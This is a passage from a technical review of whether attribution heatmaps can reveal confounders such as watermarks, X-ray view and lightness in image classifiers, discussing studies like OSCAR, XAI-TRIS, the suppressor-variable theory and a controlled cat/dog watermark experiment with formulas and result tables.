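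Choosing which map to show has a similar effect within a single model. If a method highlights the watermark in only one map out of ten, someone who looks at 50 independent maps has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one that highlights it, whether or not the model is confounded.

### A pneumonia model and the direction of the X-ray

Janizek, Erion, DeGrave and colleagues (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, report a case in which the heatmaps were not much help. In a frontal chest X-ray, the rays can pass through the patient from front to back or from back to front. Patients who are too ill to go to the scanner usually get the front-to-back view from a portable machine, so this view normally goes with more disease. In the training data, from a Stanford collection called CheXpert, it was the other way round: 2.1% of front-to-back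 X-rays had the pneumonia label, compared with 3.9% of the others. (Strictly speaking, view is partly a consequence of illness here, but it causes the same trouble as a confounder because its link to pneumonia can change from one hospital to the next.)

The pneumonia network had an area under the ROC curve of 0.791 on Stanford patients and 0.703 on X-rays from another hospital system. To find out whether it relied on the view, Janizek and colleagues first trained a separate network to recognise the view itself, which it did perfectly on the test images. They computed an attribution map for this second network with Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over baselines drawn from the training images. The map highlighted the text and laterality markers, but also pixels all over the image, including the lungs.

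This makes the confounder hard to find on an attribution map. A pneumonia model that relied on the view could have high attribution in the lungs, where a good model should also have it, so the location of the attribution would not reveal the shortcut.

Janizek and colleagues therefore tested the model's output rather than the pixels. They trained a small network to predict the view from the pneumonia score alone, a single number per X-ray. If the score is independent of the view, no such network can do better than chance. The network did much better than chance for the view, but no better than chance for the patient's sex. Sex is a good negative control because a network can predict it from the X-ray almost perfectly (area under the curve of 0.9997), but it has almost nothing to do with pneumonia in these data, where the rates are 2.39% in men and 2.42% in women.

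They also built training sets of 20,000 X-rays, half from each view and 5% with pneumonia overall, and varied how unevenly the pneumonia cases were split between the views.

| Ratio of pneumonia rates between the views | Guessing the view from the pneumonia score (area under the curve) | Recognising pneumonia at the other hospital (area under the curve) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.496 | 0.651 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.756 | 0.624 |
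| 10 to 1 | 0.918 | 0.585 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.944 | 0.575 |

A perfect pneumonia detector would reveal very little about the view, even though pneumonia is more common in one view than in the other. Pneumonia is rare enough that the detector's answers would give an area under the curve of only about 0.52 at a ratio of 2 to 1, and 0.55 at 100 to 1. An imperfect detector might respond to how ill patients look in general, which also differs between the views, but then the score of the model with a 1-to-1 ratio should have revealed the view too.

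The test needs a record of the view for each X-ray, so it can only check for a confounder that someone already suspects, and it doesn't locate the confounder in the image. Janizek and colleagues found that a second pneumonia model, trained so that its score no longer revealed the view, had less attribution in the lower right corner, outside the lungs. This model performed better than the first at the other hospital (0.739) and worse at Stanford (0.747). However, the researchers could not tell from the maps how much the view had mattered to either model. They think maps can help to identify questionable behaviour but can hardly rule it out.

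### Statistics over whole datasets

Two methods from 2025 average attribution maps over many images instead of relying on a single striking map. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces one of them, OSCAR. The confounder it studies is a person's sex, which can affect a whole image without leaving anything as obvious as a watermark. OSCAR uses three models: the one being audited, a balanced model trained for the same task, and an attribute model trained to predict sex. If the audited model uses sex as a shortcut, its maps should resemble the attribute model's maps more than the task alone would explain.

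To measure this, they divide each heatmap into regions, average the attribution in each region, rank the regions from most to least important, and take each region's median rank over the test images. This gives one profile per model. The simple correlation between the audited profile $T$ and the attribute profile $A$ would include whatever any two maps of the same pictures have in common. So Achara and colleagues use the partial correlation, which removes the part of each profile that the balanced profile $B$ can predict:

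$$\rho_{TA\cdot B}=\frac{r_{TA}-r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}}$$

If $r_{TA}=0.6$, $r_{TB}=0.8$ and $r_{AB}=0.75$, the partial correlation is zero. The audited and attribute models agree fairly well, but no more than expected from how closely each agrees with the balanced model.

OSCAR was tested on deliberately confounded models that predicted hair colour from celebrity photographs, fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. For the photographs and X-rays, only 50 of 10,000 training images broke the link between sex and label. With Grad-CAM, the partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for the photographs, 0.76 to 0.92 for the X-rays and 0.89 for the brain scans.

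The more persuasive result came from weakening the confounding. As the share of training images that broke the link rose to 40%, accuracy in the worst-performing group improved and the partial correlation fell to around zero for the X-rays and below zero for the photographs. For the X-rays, the simple correlation between the audited and attribute maps hardly changed, so comparing only those two maps would have shown much the same agreement with or without the shortcut.

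One of OSCAR's significance tests shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often the correlation is as large as the real one. The resulting p-values are probably too small. For the ResNet50 networks, Grad-CAM produces a map of only 7 by 7 cells, which is then enlarged, so neighbouring regions have similar ranks. Shuffling destroys that smoothness, and two unrelated smooth maps can agree more closely than two shuffled ones. The test also doesn't measure how often an unconfounded model would get a high score. The models with weaker confounding are more informative about that, as are the 100 training runs that Achara and colleagues used to show that the partial correlation was stable on the photographs.

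They also used the regions that contributed most to the correlation to reweight the model's features. For ResNet50 on the photographs, this raised accuracy from 21% to 75% in the group where the model did worst, while moving the same weights to random places left it at 21% on average. The regions therefore affected the model's behaviour, at least in this case. On the X-rays, reweighting gave a small gain for one type of network and a slight loss for the other.

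OSCAR has a partial control for salience. If a bright structure attracts attribution in every model, it ranks highly in the balanced profile too, and the partial correlation removes it. This works only as far as the effect of salience in the other two profiles is a linear function of the balanced profile. There is no baseline computed from the images alone. (Achara and colleagues do run an edge filter over the test images, but only to decide where to draw some of the regions.)

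Segment Attribution Tables, from Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, average over named things instead of fixed places. Hinns and Martens argue that SpRAy mostly groups maps by position, so a watermark that moved around would end up in several groups, as the horse tag did in upright and wide photographs. They have a segmentation model outline parts of each picture, such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark", and compute the mean attribution inside each outline $M$:

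$$\bar a_M=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p\in M}A_p$$

They then rank the segments within each picture by the size of this mean and average each segment's rank over all pictures in which it appears. They point out that this average means little unless it is compared with another, such as the average for a different segment or a different version of the model.

In one experiment, Hinns and Martens compared a network trained on images of actions in typical surroundings, such as climbing on rock, with a network whose training set also included unusual surroundings. The tables for the second network showed more attribution to the person and generally less to the rock or water. But they had also cropped and flipped the second network's training images, so the surroundings were not the only difference between the networks.

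In a second experiment, closer to the horse case, Hinns and Martens put watermarks in random corners of zebra photographs and trained networks to tell zebras from horses, varying the share of zebras with a mark. They computed the tables on one fixed set of watermarked test images. With 15% or more of the zebras marked in training, the watermark stood out clearly among the 12 segments. Its average rank was about 2.3 at 25% and eventually reached 1.5 as the share rose.

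Every network saw the same test images, so the watermark was equally salient for all of them, and salience alone cannot explain why its rank changed with training. Salience may still partly explain how high the watermark ranked, since there was again no baseline computed from the images alone. Hinns and Martens also put "watermark" on the segmentation model's list themselves, so the table confirmed a suspicion they already had.

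They argue that the tables are more sensitive than accuracy. At a 25% share, adding watermarks to the test images changed accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points, and the change became large only at higher shares, where it reached up to 50 points. But a false alarm would also produce a highly ranked watermark and nearly unchanged predictions. The networks may have begun to use the watermark, but too weakly to change many decisions. Measuring how much the zebra score changes when the watermark is added to a clean image would test this.

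## What theory says attributions can and cannot separate

A heatmap can highlight a feature that carries no information about the label, even when the model is as good as it could be and the map describes it correctly. Suppose $s$ is the label, +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and $d$ is the lighting, also +1 or −1 and independent of the animal. One pixel sits on the animal and records both, while another sits on the background and records only the lighting:

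$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The background pixel is useless on its own, because bright backgrounds are equally common with dogs and cats. The animal pixel on its own gives the right answer three times in four. Values of 2 and −2 settle the question, but half the time the pixel is 0 and one can only guess. Subtracting the background pixel gives the label every time:

$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = s$$

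So the best model gives the background pixel a weight of −1, although it is a pure suppressor. For a linear model, Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gives each feature an attribution equal to its weight times its value. Gradient-times-input gives the same result, as does the epsilon rule of LRP if we ignore the tiny $\epsilon$.

| Label $s$ | Lighting $d$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Attribution to $x_1$ | Attribution to $x_2$ |
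|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

When the label and the lighting differ, the background pixel (the suppressor) gets all of the attribution and the animal pixel gets none. Over the four cases, the absolute attributions average 1 for each pixel. With the signs kept, the average over dogs alone is 1 for the animal pixel and 0 for the background pixel. Taking absolute values therefore discards the information that would have distinguished the two pixels here.

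The example goes back to work on linear models that Stefan Haufe and others published in 2014. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, solved a more general version with Gaussian noise in both features. If the noise has standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $c$, the best weights satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

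This is the slope for predicting the informative feature's noise from the suppressor's, with the sign reversed because the model subtracts that noise. If the correlation is 0.8 and the informative feature has three times as much noise, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large in magnitude as the informative feature's. Looking only at the highest-ranked features therefore does not rule out suppressors.

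Wilming and colleagues derived how a range of methods would treat this model. The gradient, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give the suppressor some importance. So do counterfactual explanations, which find the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision. A few less common methods give it exactly zero. One of them, Pattern, replaces each feature's weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, which in the dog example is 1 for the animal pixel and 0 for the background. The successful methods all use the training data, including the correlations between features, whereas most heatmap methods use only the model and one image.

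Using the data is not always enough. One version of SHAP fills in hidden features with values that are likely given the visible ones, but when the animal pixel is 0 and the background pixel is −1, this version still assigns each pixel half the credit. Deleting highlighted pixels and measuring the loss of accuracy does not reveal the problem either. Deleting the background pixel lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%, so a map that highlights it passes the test.

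Haufe and colleagues conclude that common attribution methods lack the statistical association property, which requires any feature given importance to be statistically associated with the label. They consider the property necessary but not sufficient for finding confounders. A watermark that co-occurs with horses is associated with the label "horse", as is the horse itself, so the property can't separate the two.

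### Whether this is an error

An attribution of −1 to the background pixel is defensible, however, because it correctly describes the function $f$. The output would be 1 higher if that pixel were 0 and the animal pixel stayed the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that failures of this kind occur because people use a method to answer a question it was not designed to answer. The map is correct if "detect" means showing what influenced a prediction, but wrong if it means finding features that carry information about the label.

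Whether the model even "uses" the lighting depends on what one changes. Painting over the background pixel changes the output, but brightening the whole scene raises both pixels by the same amount and leaves the output unchanged. Haufe and colleagues raise the same doubt about the phrase "using a feature", with an example in which the model's output is statistically independent of the suppressor.

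A watermark that overlaps the animal can act as a suppressor, like the lighting. If a balanced model has learned to subtract the watermark, stamping it on a picture doesn't change the prediction, although the heatmap may well highlight the stamped pixels. The spurious score can therefore distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut when their heatmaps look alike.

It is unclear how much suppressors matter in real image models. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports simulations in which LIME, SHAP, LRP and other methods failed to reject them, but notes that the size of the effect in practice is hard to estimate and may differ a lot between applications.

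### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) looked for the same problem in images whose informative pixels they knew. They drew T and L shapes, each made of four blocks, on 64-by-64-pixel backgrounds and trained three kinds of model to classify the images. In the simplest task, each image had either a T near one corner or an L near the opposite one. In another, the shape could appear anywhere, in any of four rotations. In the XOR task, every image had both shapes, each either added to or subtracted from the background, and the label depended on whether the two had the same sign.

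The backgrounds were plain noise, blurred noise or photographs. Blurring creates suppressors because a pixel beside the figure then carries information about the noise underneath the figure. As expected, most of the 16 attribution methods produced less accurate maps when the background was blurred. One measure of accuracy was the share of attribution that fell inside the figures, with 1 being perfect.

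Clark, Wilming and Haufe also scored maps that ignored the model. With blurred backgrounds, a Laplace edge filter beat nearly all the attribution methods on the moving figures and on the XOR task. This reflects poorly on the attribution methods, but it does not prove that their maps follow edges. Blurring removes sharp edges from the background and makes the figure stand out, which is ideal for an edge filter. They advise particular caution about the moving figures, which they had to make very salient before the models could classify them. The images also had no equally visible but uninformative decoy to separate the effect of salience from that of information.

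PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which apply the covariance idea to neural networks, did best on the XOR task but worse when the figure moved. Methods of this type might therefore work for a watermark in a fixed corner but less well for one whose position varies.

The XOR task also shows that the statistical association property is too strict when applied to one feature at a time, because some features matter only in combination. Each pixel of a figure is lighter than its background equally often in both classes, so by itself it is unrelated to the label, and on a strict reading of the property a map should not highlight it. Clark, Wilming and Haufe avoid this problem by also allowing a map to highlight pixels that determine the label by construction.

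### Brightness and the baseline

Brightness can affect a map without any learning, whereas a model has to learn to use a suppressor. In a linear model $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white and a baseline of zero, a pixel with value 0.9 and weight $w$ gets an attribution of $0.9w$. If the same picture is stored as a negative, $\tilde x = 1 - x$, a model with weights $-w_i$ and a suitable added constant makes exactly the same predictions. But the pixel's value is now 0.1, so its attribution is $-0.1w$, a ninth of the size.

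The ranking can flip as well. Suppose a watermark pixel has value 0.9 and a fur pixel has value 0.3, with equal weights. The watermark pixel scores three times as high as the fur pixel. In the image's negative, the values are 0.1 and 0.7, and the fur pixel scores seven times as high as the watermark pixel.

This happens because a baseline of zero is black in the original but white in the negative. Converting the baseline too, so that it stays black, makes the attribution $-w(0.1-1)=0.9w$ again. When Clark and colleagues reversed the encoding in their watermark study, they found a drop in the direction this predicts.

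A clean model can produce a false alarm. Suppose 100 pixels have the value 0.3, half with weight +1 and half with weight −1, and a watermark raises them all to 0.9. The effects cancel, so the model's output does not change, but the sum of the absolute attributions rises from 30 to 90.

This problem affects some methods more than others. The table gives the size of each method's attribution to the 0.9 pixel in the linear model.

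| Method | Original picture | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | $\lvert w\rvert$ | $\lvert w\rvert$ |
| Gradient-times-input, LRP (epsilon rule), Integrated Gradients or GradientSHAP with a zero baseline | $0.9\lvert w\rvert$ | $0.1\lvert w\rvert$ |
| Occlusion with mid-grey, or Integrated Gradients with a mid-grey baseline | $0.4\lvert w\rvert$ | $0.4\lvert w\rvert$ |

Using mid-grey as the reference value treats light and dark pixels alike, but a mid-grey pixel then scores zero however much the model depends on it. LIME and SHAP scores for image regions similarly depend on the colour used to fill hidden regions. Grad-CAM multiplies gradients by the activations of a late layer instead of by pixel values, so its scores don't depend directly on how the pixels are encoded.

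In a deep network, the gradient also varies with the image, so the pixel's value need not dominate the map, but the formula still multiplies the gradient by it. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, note that the basic LRP rule (the epsilon rule with $\epsilon = 0$) equals gradient-times-input in deep networks built only from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling.

### Maps that redraw the image

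The image also gets into Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation maps, although these methods don't multiply by the pixel values. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. They proved that if the network has enough filters, its Guided Backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever class it explains.

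Guided Backpropagation passes back only positive signals, and only through filters that responded to the image patch in question. A random filter $w$ responds to a patch $y$ if the two point in roughly the same direction. In the average over many such filters, everything cancels except the direction of the patch:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[w\,\mathbb{1}(w^\top y>0)\right]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

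Here $c$ is the standard deviation of the filter's weights, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the filter responded and 0 if it did not. Putting the patches back in place approximates the picture. With the plain gradient, the backpropagated signals have both signs and cancel, which leaves noise. Deconvolution also gives noise in this simple network because it ignores which filters responded. But if the network has max-pooling, the recorded positions of the maxima supply most of that information, and deconvolution recovers the picture.

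In a trained network, the recovery is only partial. Early filters typically respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out of the map. Nie and colleagues checked this on VGG-16, a standard photo classifier. They made a hardly noticeable change to a photograph of a panda, which led the network to classify it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution stayed almost the same. As in the earlier weight-randomisation test, Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed when the dense layers at the end of the network had random weights.

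A watermark has many edges, so this filtering will probably preserve it. Whether the watermark raises the network's score for "dog" depends partly on later layers, which these maps barely reflect.

Sixt and colleagues found that the later layers also have little effect on several other methods, including the alpha-beta rule of LRP. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, the rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries at each layer, and a long chain of such matrices tends to produce the same pattern whatever goes in. As a small illustration, take the matrix

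$$\frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

and apply it three times. Relevance that starts entirely on the first of two neurons ends up as 0.52 and 0.48, and relevance that starts entirely on the second ends up as 0.48 and 0.52. Two opposite explanations have become almost identical.

In their experiments, the affected methods produced nearly the same map for the correct class as for a random one. The similarity between the two maps was close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. The commonly used setting with $\alpha=2$ was also affected. The epsilon rule was not, because it lets positive and negative contributions offset each other. Studies that report results for LRP therefore need to specify which rule they used.

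*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends such maps, arguing that they represent the input information that goes into the decision and that the mistake is to read them as scores. If that is right, the maps have some value, but adding up the attribution inside a watermark would not measure the watermark's importance.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

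*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for methods that satisfy both completeness, the axiom about scores adding up, and linearity, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP do. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Suppose a model's input is a single pixel with value 1, and the baseline is 0. Completeness then forces the attribution to be $f(1)-f(0)$. If $f(x)=\min(2x,1)$, the attribution is 1, even though small changes to the pixel don't affect the output. The attribution is 0 for $f(x)=|2x-1|$, even though the output changes twice as fast as the pixel. The attribution depends on the model's output at the baseline, which is far from the image, but an auditor may want to know how the model behaves near the image.

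The theorem generalises this. Choose any attribution value for a feature, and any way in which the output might respond to changes in that feature near the image. Some model in the class has both. It follows that, for any test that uses only the attribution to decide whether the output is sensitive to the feature,

$$\text{hit rate} \le \text{false-alarm rate}$$

where both rates are the worst that can occur over the models in question. Coin tossing achieves as much.

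This result assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes being considered. The class of models must also include functions that behave as required near the image and are piecewise linear elsewhere, which neural networks of reasonable size can represent. The result does not apply to linear models, because their slope cannot change, or to the plain gradient when the question concerns sufficiently small changes.

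The guarantee is about the worst case, so Integrated Gradients may still work for most networks that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average behavior. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope of the curve between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of several real datasets. On images, every method they tried, including the gradient and LIME, performed close to chance. However, their features were single pixels, and the effect of changing one pixel is weak evidence about the effect of a watermark that covers hundreds.

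They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model, then measuring it by running the model many times. For a suspected watermark, that means adding and removing the watermark. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a separate limit, which is that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

### One dataset, three histories

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns whether the model's output depends on a feature. Even complete knowledge of the model would not settle whether that feature is a confounder. Suppose a bright mark appears on some medical scans, and 100 patients divide as follows.

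| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Mark | 40 | 10 |
| No mark | 10 | 40 |

The mark may be a defect that half the patients were born with and that makes most of its carriers ill. It may be damage that the illness causes in 80% of the people who have it and that other things cause in 20% of healthy people. Or it may be a stamp that appears on every scan from a hospital where 80% of patients are ill and on no scans from a hospital where 20% are ill. The mark is a confounder only in the last case.

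All three histories can produce the same images with the same labels. A network trained on them would then have the same weights, so an attribution method that takes only the network and an image would have to return the same map. Methods like Pattern, which also use the training data, cannot distinguish the histories either, because those data are the same too. They can reject a suppressor because its association with the label is zero, but here the association is equally strong in all three cases.

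The missing information has to come from outside the dataset. A hospital could get some of it by scanning a few of its patients on the other hospital's machine and checking whether the mark disappears, which would show that the mark was a stamp.

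## Same test images, differently trained models: the watermark and lightness experiments

A heatmap might show whether a network has learned to use an artifact, even though it can't show how the artifact got into the data. Clark and colleagues tested this most directly in 2026. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, let some of them learn to associate a watermark with dogs, and computed heatmaps for all of them on the same test images. If the heatmaps reflect what a network has learned about the watermark, the watermark should get clearly more attribution in the confounded networks than in the others.

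The 2026 paper is presented as the first controlled study of the question. That is a little generous, because Adebayo and colleagues and Cardozo and colleagues had already compared networks that relied on an artifact with networks that did not. Its main advance is including both balanced and clean networks.

### The networks and their reliance on the watermark

The data were 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels. The watermark was a Q-shaped logo with a line of text, placed in the upper part of the picture. It appeared in 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs in the confounded set, in half of each in the balanced set, and in none in the clean set. All three sets used the same photographs, split the same way into 6,720 for training, 1,440 for validation and 1,440 for testing. There were five such splits, and five networks were trained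 on each from different random weights, which gave 25 networks per kind of training.

The watermark was translucent. If $x$ is a pixel's value, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and $m$ is the watermark's value at that pixel, between 0.2 and 0.4, the new value is

$$x' = 1 - m(1-x)$$

A black pixel rises to between 0.6 and 0.8, and a mid-grey one to between 0.8 and 0.9. The mark is therefore bright with sharp edges, and some of the photograph still shows through it.

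Clark and colleagues then ran every network on all three kinds of test set. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for telling dogs from cats.

| Training images | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Clean | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The confounded networks did best when the watermark was associated with dogs, but their area under the curve fell from 0.923 to 0.790 when it no longer was. The balanced networks did about equally well on all the test sets. This shows, without any heatmap, that the confounded networks relied on the watermark. Their score dropped less on images without watermarks, probably because the missing mark pushed all the pictures towards "cat" by a similar amount. Such a shift leaves the ranking of the pictures mostly intact,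 and the area under the curve depends only on that ranking.

### What the heatmaps highlighted

The attribution methods were Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, LRP with the epsilon rule and LRP with the alpha-beta rule ($\alpha=2$, $\beta=-1$). The two model-free baselines were a Laplace filter, which finds edges by comparing each pixel with its four neighbours, and the image itself, with bright pixels counted as important.

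To score a map, Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every attribution, averaged over the colour channels to get $a_i$ for each pixel, and compared the watermark's pixels $\mathcal{W}$ with the whole image:

$$\mathrm{RIW}=\frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{W}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{W}}a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}a_i}$$

RIW stands for relative importance on the watermark. A value of 1 means the watermark's pixels get, on average, as much attribution as the average pixel in the image. The watermark covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, or 12%, so an RIW of 2 means the watermark gets 24% of the image's attribution.

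Every test photograph appeared once with the watermark and once without. If the mark stands out because it carries information about the label, it should do so only for the confounded networks. If the cause is suppression, the mark should stand out for the confounded and balanced networks; if novelty, only for the clean ones; and if salience, for all three. Clark and colleagues also allowed for a combination of these causes or one they had not thought of.

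These are the average scores for cat images, with the watermark and then without it.

| Method | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | Clean networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 / 1.06 | 1.36 / 1.08 | 1.82 / 1.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 / 1.11 | 1.72 / 1.03 | 2.44 / 1.17 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.87 / 1.10 | 1.70 / 1.03 | 2.38 / 1.16 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 1.97 / 1.17 | 1.76 / 1.08 | 2.32 / 1.19 |
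| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 2.11 / 1.01 | 1.77 / 0.99 | 3.18 / 1.13 |
| Edge filter (no network) | 1.79 / 1.07 | 1.79 / 1.07 | 1.79 / 1.07 |
| Image itself (no network) | 1.40 / 0.97 | 1.40 / 0.97 | 1.40 / 0.97 |

The confounded networks' maps highlight the watermark, as the horse heatmap did. The balanced networks' maps highlight it almost as strongly, and the clean networks' maps highlight it even more. The edge filter, which doesn't use any network, gives the watermark about the same score as Integrated Gradients does for the balanced networks.

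Clark and colleagues summarise this by how much of the variance in RIW each factor explains. Across all three kinds of network, whether the image had a watermark explained between 45% (Deconvolution) and 67% (LRP with the epsilon rule) of the variance. Whether the network was confounded or balanced explained only 2% or 3%, depending on the method. They conclude that attribution depends on salience and hardly at all on what the network has learned.

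The clean networks don't quite fit that conclusion. With Integrated Gradients, adding the watermark to a cat image increased RIW by 0.69 in the balanced networks, 0.78 in the confounded ones and 1.27 in the clean ones. If the balanced networks show what happens in any network that is used to the watermark, then the association with dogs added 0.09 and novelty added 0.58. For LRP with the alpha-beta rule, the association added 0.31 and novelty 1.26. So training affects these maps a lot, but mostly through whether the network has seen watermarks before, and the increase is larger in clean networks than in confounded ones, the opposite of what someone looking for confounders needs. For Deconvolution, whether a network was balanced or clean explained 33% of the variance.

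The paper treats informativeness, suppression and novelty as ruled out in one passage, but says in another that informativeness and novelty can't be completely dismissed. The numbers support the second passage, but they do count against suppression as a main cause, since the balanced networks had the chance to learn it and scored lowest.

Moving the watermark to a random place in each picture changed little. The confounded networks still relied on it (0.918 on confounded test images and 0.793 on balanced ones), and the distributions of RIW looked much the same. This similarity is also evidence against the informativeness explanation, which predicts a smaller difference between marked and unmarked images when the position is fixed, because a particular empty spot is informative only in that case.

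Clark and colleagues also looked for the pattern that accounts for most of the variation among the 1,440 maps of watermarked images. The watermark was clearly visible in that pattern for every attribution method and every kind of training. But the watermark has the same shape and position in every picture, while the cats and dogs do not, so this analysis will tend to find the watermark even if the animals get more attribution in each map. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much attribution the animals received.

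### Reversing the colours

If brightness itself attracts attribution, storing the same pictures with black as 1 and white as 0 should change the maps. Clark and colleagues trained new networks on pictures encoded this way. The confounded networks still relied on the watermark, with an area under the curve of 0.922 on confounded test images and 0.782 on balanced ones.

For GradientSHAP and LRP with the epsilon rule, adding the watermark now lowered the attribution in its area instead of raising it, for all three kinds of network. Integrated Gradients did the same for confounded and balanced networks and showed no visible change for clean ones. An auditor using any of these methods on a confounded network would see attribution in the watermark's area fall when the watermark appears, although the network relies on the watermark about as much as before.

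The size of the reversal is not surprising given how the watermark changes pixel values. In the reversed encoding, a pixel's value is $1-x$, and the watermark reduces it to $m(1-x)$, 20% to 40% of its original value. With an all-zero baseline, methods that multiply by the pixel's value will therefore tend to give watermarked pixels smaller attributions, as happened in the linear model of the last section.

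Integrated Gradients measures attributions relative to a baseline, and a bright watermark differs a lot from black but hardly at all from white. Knowing this does not help an auditor much, because few people who check a heatmap for confounding have a reason to prefer black to white, and here that choice decides whether they see the watermark. The study did not test whether a neutral baseline, such as mid-grey or an average image, would do better.

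Unlike the other three methods, deconvolution and LRP with the alpha-beta rule highlighted the watermark in both encodings, as the edge filter does, because an edge is equally sharp in a picture and its negative. Salience therefore seems to mean brightness for those three methods and edges or contrast for these two. Clark and colleagues infer from the reversal that raw brightness matters more than edges, which is right only for the three methods. Two versions of LRP moved in opposite directions on the same networks and images, so readers can't assess the claim that "LRP highlights the watermark" without knowing which rule was used.

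### Lightness as a confounder

In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues used lightness as the confounder, which affects the whole image, whereas a watermark occupies one place in it. They took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles from COCO, a large public photo collection, and stored each pixel as hue, lightness and saturation. They gave all the pictures the same distribution of lightness before creating two sets. For the confounded set, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. For the balanced set, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter.

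The confounded networks relied on lightness even more than they had on the watermark. They scored 0.968 on confounded test images but only 0.643 on balanced ones. The balanced networks scored between 0.89 and 0.90 on all the test sets.

Here the score was the attribution to the lightness channel divided by the average attribution to the three channels, so it is 1 if all three channels get equal attribution and 3 if lightness gets all of it. In the confounded set, darkness is evidence for an animal and brightness is equally good evidence for a vehicle. A method that tracks this information should therefore give lightness a higher score in both dark and bright pictures than in normal ones, and only for the confounded networks.

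Four of the five methods instead scored lightness higher in bright pictures and lower in dark ones, however the network was trained. One would expect this of methods that multiply by pixel values, though the alpha-beta rule did it too. Training had some effect, as the scores for dark, normal and bright pictures were further apart in the confounded networks, most clearly with the alpha-beta rule. But this mostly exaggerated the existing bias towards bright pictures, and lightness did not stand out in dark pictures even when the networks had learned to associate darkness with animals.

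Deconvolution was the exception and showed the correct pattern. Its scores did not depend on lightness for balanced and clean networks, and were slightly higher in both dark and bright pictures for confounded networks. This is odd for a method that can approximately redraw the input image, and Deconvolution did not stand out in the same way on watermarks. One success on one kind of confounder is a weak reason to prefer it, but it is an exception to the study's general conclusion about salience.

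### How small is the effect of confounding?

The figure of 2% to 3% understates the difference between confounded and balanced networks. Half of the pooled images have no watermark, and the two kinds of network give similar scores on those images. The large difference between images with and without the watermark also adds greatly to the total variance, which reduces the share due to training. An auditor who sees a watermark on a heatmap needs to know how the networks differ on watermarked images.

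The published averages allow a rough calculation, which is not in the paper. Clark and colleagues give a standard error for each average over 720 cat or 720 dog images, so multiplying it by $\sqrt{720}$, or about 26.8, recovers the standard deviation. For Integrated Gradients on watermarked cats, the standard error is 0.009 for both kinds of network, which gives a standard deviation of 0.24. The averages are 1.89 and 1.72, so the gap is

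$$\frac{1.89-1.72}{0.24}\approx 0.7 \text{ standard deviations}$$

As a check, standard deviations recovered this way almost exactly reproduce the paper's figures for Integrated Gradients, in which the presence of the watermark accounts for about 70% of the variance and the difference between confounded and balanced training accounts for 2%.

The table gives the same calculation for each method. The published standard errors have only three decimals, so the values are approximate, especially for Deconvolution.

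| Method | Confounded above balanced, cats | Confounded above balanced, dogs | Clean above confounded, cats | Clean above confounded, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
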